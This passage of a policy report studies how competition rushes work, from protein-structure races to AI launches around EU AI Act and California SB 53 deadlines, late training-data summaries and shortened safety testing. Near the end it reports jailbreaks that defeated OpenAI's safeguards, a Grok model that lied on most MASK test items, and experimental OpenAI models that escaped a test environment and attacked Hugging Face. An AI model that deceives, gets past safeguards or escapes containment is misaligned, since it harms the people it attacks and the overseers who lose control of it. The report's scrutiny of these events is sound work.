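Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams usually keep their progress secret, so each has to decide how long to keep improving its work without knowing how close its rivals are to publishing.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this choice using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit protein structures. They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. They measured each project's length from the day the team collected its X-ray data to the day it deposited the structure. This leaves out the work of growing the crystals, which can take even longer.

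To measure quality, they combined three scores that the archive reports for each structure: the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the finished model predicts a portion of the data that the team set aside, and the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at physically unlikely angles. These scores measure how well a team did the work and don't depend on how important the protein is.

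Competition was harder to measure, because Hill and Stein needed to know how worried a team was about rivals. They reasoned that important proteins would attract more rivals, so they used facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how often other researchers would cite the work. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

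About 10 percent of the high-ranked projects ended in a close race, in which a rival had already deposited the same structure when the winner's came out, compared with about 6 percent of low-ranked projects. Teams finished the high-ranked projects about two and a half months (11 percent) sooner. Their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move a structure from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter.

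Important proteins might be harder to work on, but adjusting for the protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about being first. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other labs. They spent slightly longer on important proteins than on others, and the quality of their structures fell less than at other labs. If the extra difficulty of important proteins is the same for both kinds of team, competition shortened the important projects by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

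The structural genomics groups were also faster overall, averaging 0.6 years per structure against 1.7 for other labs, largely because they rarely wrote papers. Their work was at least as good as the other labs'. A short project is therefore not necessarily rushed, and neither is a model that an AI developer releases only a few months after its last one.

A survey experiment supports the idea that competition causes the rush. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival was almost certainly doing the same work, and others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. Planned quality checks fell by much less, about 3 percent overall and 5 to 10 percent for repeating key experiments or running extra ones. People may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks, and only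 about one in ten of those invited completed the survey. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar responses in most other fields.

The scientists rushed even though losing a race did them fairly little harm. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that winners got more attention but that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. This fits the preemption model described earlier, in which even a slight advantage from going first causes a rush.

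Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding such races. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually didn't compete to solve the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

The most important projects were also the most rushed. If AI developers behave similarly, they will hurry most with their flagship models, where an undetected dangerous ability could do the most harm. But the reward for hurrying may be smaller in AI, because a leading model's advantage fades within months, whereas a scientist who publishes first keeps the credit permanently. Developers also hear rumours about their rivals' launch dates, and may hurry less when no launch seems close. All of this would be hard to test, because no public archive both records when each developer finished training a model and scores every model's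 safety in the same way.

### How much later work repaired

Other scientists often solved the same protein's structure again and improved on it. Hill and Stein estimate that these later versions recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improved version appeared after an average of 3.1 years and the best after 4.1 years. Until then, anyone who needed an accurate structure, for example to design a drug, had to use the poorer one or wait.

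Redoing structures was also expensive, because a better structure usually requires new crystals and new X-ray data. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The upper figure counts all 54,816 repeated structures, but only 20,420 of them improved on the original. At Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of $120,000 per structure, the improved ones cost about $2.5 billion. Even this may be too high, since scientists would probably have improved some of the structures without a race.

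An AI developer can often repair a model much faster. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the new version at once. The repair doesn't undo harm people have already done with the old version. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a safer version but can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and those who want the dangerous ability have the least reason to switch.

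## AI release dates before and after legal deadlines

The EU's AI Act offers the best test so far of whether AI developers rush to release models before a rule takes effect, because it benefited models released before a cutoff date that lawmakers had set a year ahead. Companies can also respond by delaying the paperwork until regulators can penalize them, temporarily keeping a model out of Europe, or persuading lawmakers to move the date.

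### What missing the EU cut-off cost

Since 2 August 2025, companies that place a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to document it, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies that provide such a model must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

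A provider whose model was already on the market has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also exempt that provider from retraining the model or recovering training records that would be disproportionately hard to get, as long as it discloses and justifies the gaps.

Providers that missed the cut-off had to comply at once, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. In *EU AI Act's staggered timeframe might be more fiction than reality* (March 2025), Bertuzzi described the rules as toothless until then. But the law firm Simmons & Simmons warned in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) that companies could face private lawsuits from the first day.

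Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million, far more than under the US state laws. But on the figures given earlier, a typical model launched in early August 2025 would be off the market by about December 2026, so a developer that missed the cut-off by a few days risked fines for only about the model's last four months.

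### Which later versions share the exemption

On the Commission's reading, the exemption also covers improved versions of a model, which makes it more useful to developers. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, which builds a model's general abilities) as the same model, whether the work happens before or after launch. So if a company launched a model in July 2025 and released a much better version in January 2026 after further training, the January version would also have until August 2027 to comply. If the January model came from a new pre-training run instead, it would have to comply at once.

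The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the computing operations that went into the original. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes.

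According to Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?*, earlier working documents applied the one-third test to the original developer as well. Dropping that requirement made an early release more valuable, because a developer can now do any amount of further training on an exempt model. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and the law firm says only that they would support a developer's argument for keeping the exemption.

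The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the cut-off. At the start of that month, Simmons & Simmons still considered it unclear whether modified versions would be exempt. Developers therefore learned about the most generous part of the exemption too late to plan a training run around it. A company with a nearly finished model could still have released an early version in late July and improved it afterwards.

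Google launched Deep Think, a slower and more thorough version of Gemini 2.5, on 1 August 2025, the last day before the cut-off. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on sale, so if Deep Think came from the same pre-training run, it would have shared that model's exemption whenever it was released.

A model's legal date is the day it is first supplied in the EU in any form, such as a programming interface, a cloud service or a chatbot. The Commission also treats a model that a company uses only internally as supplied if that use is essential to a service the company sells or affects the rights of people in the EU.

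### Launches around three legal dates

The table lists the main language models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI launched within 45 days of the EU cut-off or of 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. It leaves out small models, image and speech models, and new variants of models already on sale. For 2 August 2026, when EU fines became possible, it shows one example, the launch of Kimi K3 by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Dates come from the developers' announcements, except for Kimi K3's, which come from Commey, and GPT-5.2's, which is the date it was placed on the market according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026). The last column uses the lists in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin that searches for the training-data summaries the EU requires.

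| Legal date | Model | Launch | Days from legal date | Training-data summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 24 before | Not due until 2027 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | 3 after | Listed as missing |
| | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 3 after | Listed as missing |
| | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 5 after | On neither list |
| 1 January 2026 | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 | 45 before | On neither list |
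| | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 44 before | Found |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 38 before | Listed as missing |
| | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 21 before | Found |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | 35 after | Listed as missing |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 35 after | On neither list |
| 2 August 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), online access | 16 July 2026 | 17 before | On neither list |
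| | Kimi K3, downloadable weights | 27 July 2026 | 6 before | On neither list |

One launch came shortly before the EU cut-off and three came shortly after. If developers had rushed to qualify for the exemption, more launches should have come before the cut-off than after it. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models in the first five days after the cut-off, when the deadline model described earlier predicts a gap.

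GPT-5 would have qualified for the exemption if OpenAI had launched it six days earlier. Perhaps OpenAI couldn't finish sooner, or perhaps it didn't want to give up six days of testing and preparation to avoid fines that were a year away. GPT-5 may also have been exempt anyway, if it came from the same pre-training run as a model OpenAI already sold in Europe. Whatever the reason, the launch is evidence that OpenAI, which has the best-known model, did not respond strongly to this cut-off.

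Companies probably didn't rush to release models before California's SB 53 took effect, although the six launches around New Year look more like a rush. Four came before the law and two after, and Green points out in *The Governance Crisis* that the first four came from different companies within 25 days. But the last of those four came three weeks before the law took effect, and a company trying to avoid a reporting duty would have had no reason to release that early. The holiday lull and the small saving from avoiding SB 53's reports, both mentioned earlier, also make a rush unlikely. One of the two later models, GPT-5.3-Codex, became the subject of a complaint under SB 53.

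Launching a general-purpose model just before 2 August 2026 did not protect its provider from fines. From that day, the Commission could fine providers for breaching any duty that already applied, even if the model had launched earlier. The only exemption tied to that date was four extra months to start marking AI-generated output. By that summer the US government was also directly influencing launch dates, which would make any count of launches around 2 August harder to interpret.

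Kimi K3 also shows that it can matter a lot which launch date a researcher uses. Moonshot offered the model online on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. The earlier date matters for EU law, provided that Europeans could use the online version, but the later date matters more to someone worried about copies that can't be withdrawn.

### The same count on dates with no rule

As a check, the table repeats these counts for placebo dates, on which no rule changed, using the same four companies and selection of models. The placebo dates are the first of each month from April to November 2025, except those within 45 days of either legal date.

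| Date | Launches in the 45 days before | Launches in the 45 days from that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 May 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 June 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 October 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 November 2025 | 1 | 5 |
| **2 August 2025 (EU cut-off)** | **1** | **3** |
| **1 January 2026 (SB 53)** | **4** | **2** |

The split around 1 April 2025 is four models before the date (Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two after it (GPT-4.1 and o3), the same as around New Year. The most uneven split is around 1 November 2025. Launches come in clusters, so a placebo date near the edge of a cluster can look like a deadline that companies rushed to beat or waited for.

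With so few launches, even a strong response to the deadlines would be hard to detect. If each of the four launches around the EU cut-off were equally likely to fall before or after it, at least three would fall on the same side 62 percent of the time. Even if all four had come before the cut-off, chance alone would produce that result one time in sixteen. Across both legal dates combined, five launches came before and five after.

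The counts also depend on which models are included. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February 2026, two or three days too late to count, and would have made the New Year split four to three. Including cheaper models or more companies would give larger numbers, but minor models probably matter less to a company deciding whether to hurry. The counts rule out a rush on the scale of the tobacco filings of March 2011, but not the possibility that one developer brought one launch forward by a week.

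### Training-data summaries that arrived with the fines

Developers' paperwork follows the legal calendar much more closely than their launches do. Clifford Chance notes that a provider must publish its training-data summary no later than the day it places the model on the EU market. In the Commission's template, providers mostly give broad categories, such as whether the text amounts to more than 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of words) and whether the company used licensed data, customers' data or its own web crawler. They also list the most heavily used website domains.

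In December 2025 the advocacy group Open Future looked for the summaries of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models (*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, 2025). It found only a paragraph or so of general description for each, although all three companies had promised to publish the full version by signing the EU's code of practice. In March 2026 Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) wrote that no major provider had published a full summary.

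OpenAI placed GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025 and dated its summary of the model's training content 30 July 2026, which was 231 days late and three days before fines became possible. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists 23 April 2026 as the placement date and 29 July as the last update. On 31 July the company published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a statement about how it had adapted to the AI Act.

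These are the dates of the latest updates, so earlier versions may have existed. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) evaluates an earlier version of the GPT-5.5 summary, dated 26 June, about nine weeks after the model's launch. (It gives the model's publication date as 7 August 2025, which is GPT-5's launch date and probably a copying error.) OpenAI labels both summaries "v1", so the label doesn't show whether a summary has been updated.

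An independent list makes it more likely that the GPT-5.2 summary was new in late July. Shortly before fines became possible, Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found summaries for 11 models or model families from seven providers, including GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.2. Maynard searched by hand, though, and could have missed one. Maynard later added xAI's Grok 4.5, and a second search turned up six more.

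The AI Accountability Lab published its own total on 7 August, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It has since reported two higher figures, one in *Discovered Public Summaries*.

| Date of count | Counted by | Summaries found | Summaries missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Blankvoort and Pandit | None from major providers | Not counted |
| Shortly before August 2026 | Maynard | 11 | Not counted |
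| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | 20 |
| Undated | AI Accountability Lab | 44 | Not given |
| September 2026 or later | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | 46 |

The Lab counted 39 summaries in August and 80 later because the later count covers more models. The later count must date from September or after, since it includes GPT-6 Astra, whose summary OpenAI dated 2 September. Although the number of summaries doubled, the Lab found a similar share of those it thought necessary or knew to exist, 66 percent in August and 63 percent in the later count. About a dozen of the 80 are for older Microsoft models, such as Phi-2 from 2023, that didn't need one until August 2027.

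Part of the increase comes from better searching. The Lab complains that companies put the summaries on obscure pages, and the six that Maynard found in a second search may already have been online during the first. Still, the change from none at major companies in March to dozens in August is hard to explain without the approaching fines. In August the Lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. The Lab's later list also includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

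The Lab lists Anthropic's summaries as missing for the six models from Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. It found summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and the main models after it. Anthropic may have caught up only on summaries for models it expected to still be selling once fines were possible, or some of the older models may not have needed one yet. If Opus 4.1 came from the same pre-training run as Opus 4, which Anthropic launched in May 2025, the two would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and its summary wouldn't be due until 2027.

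The same rule makes it hard to tell whether other summaries are really missing. In August the Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledged that one document could in theory cover both if Sol was built on Luna. The researchers' count of 46 "missing" summaries is therefore preliminary, and there could be fewer actual breaches.

Maynard thinks most of the companies without summaries were using the extra time the law gives older models. This can't explain every case, because Maynard's own examples include Anthropic's Fable 5, which was new in 2026.

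Open Future suggested that companies were waiting for someone else to publish first, and that they might not want to reveal how similar their training data are. Companies may also have had too little time, since the Commission published the template only on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. This could explain a late summary for GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 came out more than four months later.

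No public record shows why OpenAI finished its summaries when it did, but the dates closely fit an incentive to avoid fines. The Commission had said it would fine providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August 2026, so publishing a few days before was early enough. Delaying a document is also much easier than moving a product launch, and few customers notice. If other AI rules also have an application date and a later enforcement date, paperwork will probably cluster just before the enforcement date, as the tobacco companies' reports did in the last days before their deadline.

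The published summaries also contain little detail. The Lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many companies name the Common Crawl web archive as a source without saying which editions they used.

### Models that reached Europe late or never

A developer can also respond to a rule by launching later in Europe than elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta did this most often, for about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

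The researchers found 68 delayed or withheld releases, evidently counting the EU and the UK separately. They tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text models.

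The UK and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the UK had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Uncertainty about a rule can therefore delay a launch even if the rule would have allowed it. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider such delays when designing AI rules (*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, 2026).

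GovAI inferred the causes of the delays from public sources, including companies' statements about their own decisions. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that might have happened anyway. Delays became less common over time, and the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the first five months of 2026.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Their data include only ten months in which the Act's duties for general-purpose AI applied, and none in which the Commission could impose fines. The finding fits the launches around August 2025, when the duties took effect, apparently without delaying GPT-5.

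GovAI's study compares each model's European release date with its American one, so it could not have detected a company rushing a worldwide launch to beat a European deadline. The model would have counted as arriving on time. A delay for consumers also doesn't always change the date a model legally enters the EU market. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model available, but developers in both places got access to its programming interface on the same day. Under the guidelines, that access alone would place a model on the EU market.

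### Asking lawmakers to move the date

Companies also tried to have the deadline postponed. On 3 July 2025, a month before the deadline, 46 chief executives of European companies asked the EU to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Three days earlier, 33 startup founders and investors had complained that companies could not comply with rules that did not yet exist in a workable form. Simmons & Simmons reported that EU institutions and member states were discussing postponing the general-purpose rules.

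The complaint had some merit, because the code of practice, which explains how to comply, was due in May but came out on 10 July, and the template for training-data summaries came two weeks later. Caroli and Uuk reply in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (2025) that companies had known the date for a year and that many already followed similar voluntary commitments. They argue that a delay would penalise the companies that had prepared on time. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that helped draft the code.

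The EU kept the August 2025 date but was lenient during the first year. The European Commission said in its *General FAQ* that it would assume companies following the code were acting in good faith even if they didn't carry out all of its commitments immediately. Providers that didn't sign the code could expect more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported that the Commission at first denied there was a grace period but described it in internal documents and private meetings as a way to attract signatories. Bertuzzi thought it might have helped persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral to sign.

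The leniency probably helps explain why no developer seems to have rushed to release a model before the cut-off. A company that had signed the code could launch in the week after it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and face no risk of a fine for a year. The leniency also gave such a company little reason to publish its training-data summary on time.

In 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. The chief executives had requested two years, although their letter may not have been the reason for the delay. Some other high-risk systems got until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

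The postponement also enlarged the exemption for existing high-risk systems, which the original EU AI Act limited to those on the market before 2 August 2026. If a company launches software in November 2027 that screens job applicants for private employers, that software now qualifies for the exemption. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the start.

For a company, a postponed deadline is better than an early launch in almost every way. An early launch protects only the products the company can finish in time, and finishing them may mean cutting tests short. A postponement covers all of its products and doesn't shorten testing, though it helps competitors just as much. Companies are therefore more likely to lobby than to rush when they think a deadline can be moved, and the success of the 2026 amendment may encourage them to lobby again before December 2027.

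## AI releases and unfinished safety testing

Late paperwork about training data does little harm to a model's users, but late safety results can do more, because the developer needs those results to decide whether to release the model, in what form and with which safeguards.

Complaints about rushed testing cover four situations. A developer may launch before it has finished its tests. It may finish them but publish the results weeks later, or never. It may give outside testers too little time to find much, even if its own staff have tested the model for months. Or it may know about a bad result and launch anyway. A developer that publishes late keeps the results from others but has them itself when it launches, unlike one that has not finished testing.

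### One week to test GPT-4o

More inside information has come out about OpenAI's May 2024 launch of GPT-4o than about almost any other release. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for checking whether a new model could help cause catastrophic harm.

Three people familiar with the launch told the Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun. Testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

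OpenAI disputed the criticism but not the schedule. A member of its preparedness team told the newspaper a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. In a separate account of its safety practices, OpenAI wrote that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks.

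In April the preparedness team had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand by, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time.

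A bad result could therefore have changed which version of GPT-4o people got, but OpenAI meant to launch on schedule either way. Under the calculation described earlier, launching before a result arrives benefits a developer most when it privately expects bad news. OpenAI's employees expected the model to pass, so the company seems much more likely to have put a fixed date ahead of careful testing than to have hurried to avoid an awkward result. The newspaper's sources didn't explain why OpenAI's leaders had chosen that date.

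### Late and missing reports in 2025

Short safety tests seem to have become normal at OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

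That explanation is plausible for some tests, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Trials with human volunteers take far longer, as does retraining a model to see how much harm it could do in the wrong hands. Some researchers complained that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for risks such as help with biological weapons, where the slower methods matter most. But the comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change, because a company testing its first model of a new kind has to invent many of the tests.

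Outside testers also ran short of time. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

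OpenAI took longer over gpt-oss, a model whose weights it could not take back once people had downloaded them. OpenAI says outside experts spent several weeks reviewing how it had tested whether someone could retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch, planned for the following week, to run more safety tests.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests and released it on 5 August, three days after the EU cut-off. Under the original plan, the model would have qualified for the two-year exemption. The delay is better evidence than most release dates because OpenAI publicly departed from its plan. The company either thought the extra tests were worth more than the exemption or gave the exemption little thought.

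In three other cases that year, a developer launched a model without publishing a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model, but that the release was "experimental" and a card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. An adviser to xAI then said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch.

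If these explanations are accurate, Google and xAI had finished at least their main tests and were only late in publishing the results. Outsiders could not check this at the time. Labels such as "experimental" and "preview" also make unpublished results look less suspicious, because people expect an unfinished product to have unfinished tests. As in Dye's theory, a company with a bad result can then pass for one that has no result yet. The label did not limit the risk from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use for free within days. Such a label would also not help a company much under SB 53, since a preview can count as deployment.

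xAI also launched a model despite a result that seemed to rule it out. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the case for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model may be a bigger danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

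The company's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. A single score could easily be that close to the limit by chance. It would also be expected if staff kept adjusting a model until it passed, which would let them meet their own rule without changing the launch date.

### What the 2026 safety reports date

A three-week gap like Google's could now violate SB 53, but developers can still argue about whether a model is new. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance.

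A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it, and later added that Google had run additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that people had already been using 3.1 Pro for seven days while Google pointed to tests of 3 Pro. The timing fits that inference, but the scores are weaker evidence than they look because they compare the slower Deep Think with the standard version, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with a new model.

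OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) on 5 February, the day it launched the model. Four outside groups tested this coding model before its release. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, and the security company Irregular tested hacking skills, both on a near-final version. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access. But OpenAI does not say when any of them received the model, so readers cannot tell how long each group had to test it.

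OpenAI reports that the UK institute needed about ten hours of manual work to find a single message that got around the safeguards. With up to 200 tries at each request, the message got a forbidden answer to 78 percent of a set of test requests. OpenAI also reports that other testers spent 3,526 hours in December and January attacking one part of the safeguards, an automated filter for dangerous requests and answers. They used earlier models because they were testing the filter rather than the model. They found six methods that defeated the filter on all six sample requests, and 132 cases in which it failed to block something it should have.

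OpenAI decided that the six methods were no reason to stop the launch and that it would fix the weaknesses afterwards. It argued that attackers would still have to get past other protections, such as account monitoring. It published the weaknesses on the day of the launch.

The table gives similar dates for other 2026 releases. The dates come from Gallagher's account, Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. "Not given" means that these accounts contain no date, although the developer may have published one elsewhere.

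| Model | Outside testing began | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Before release; date undisclosed | 5 February 2026 | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | Not given | 12 February 2026 | None of its own |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Not given | About 19 February 2026 | With the release |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Not given | 9 June 2026 | Not given |
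| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Not given | Preview in June, main release in July 2026 | One for each release; dates not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not given | Early September 2026 | Published; date not given |

Missing dates are not evidence of poor testing, since a developer can test a model well without publishing the dates that show how long testers had. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which is often critical of AI companies, praised OpenAI for strong external testing and Anthropic for solid evaluations of whether its models scheme or can do AI research on their own.

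### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53, California's new AI safety law. The law lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow them. The complaint could become the first test of the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

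OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out extra safeguards for models with "High" ability in cybersecurity. Some guard against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out High ability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI released the model without the misalignment safeguards.

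OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. In a note in the system card, it said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes, such as benchmarks of command-line work.

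Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous. According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch.

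The last argument is the most relevant to timing. OpenAI published its narrower reading on the day it released the first model to benefit from it, which makes the reading look convenient even if OpenAI sincerely holds it. However, postponing the public release might not have solved the problem, because the note concerns models running inside the company, where staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of that use checked the model's activity only after the fact, and would not have been adequate if the framework had required full safeguards.

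California has not announced any finding on the complaint. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the Midas Project made a further accusation, about documents that OpenAI had written to satisfy regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers SB 53 and the EU's rules. Forlini reports that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

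OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that it had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. But the older framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it assigned the tiers and only failed to publish them, or never assigned them and so launched three times without finishing an assessment it had promised.

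A developer can also avoid such disputes by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for legal compliance. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary safety policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. Publishing it took little effort and didn't require Anthropic to move a launch to fit the law's effective date.

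The state eventually sued OpenAI over something else. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August to expand the law's safeguards.

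*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the lawsuit, accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It concerns unreleased models, so a later release date would not have protected anyone from this attack. More testing might not have helped either, because the attack happened during testing.

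### Models that developers held back

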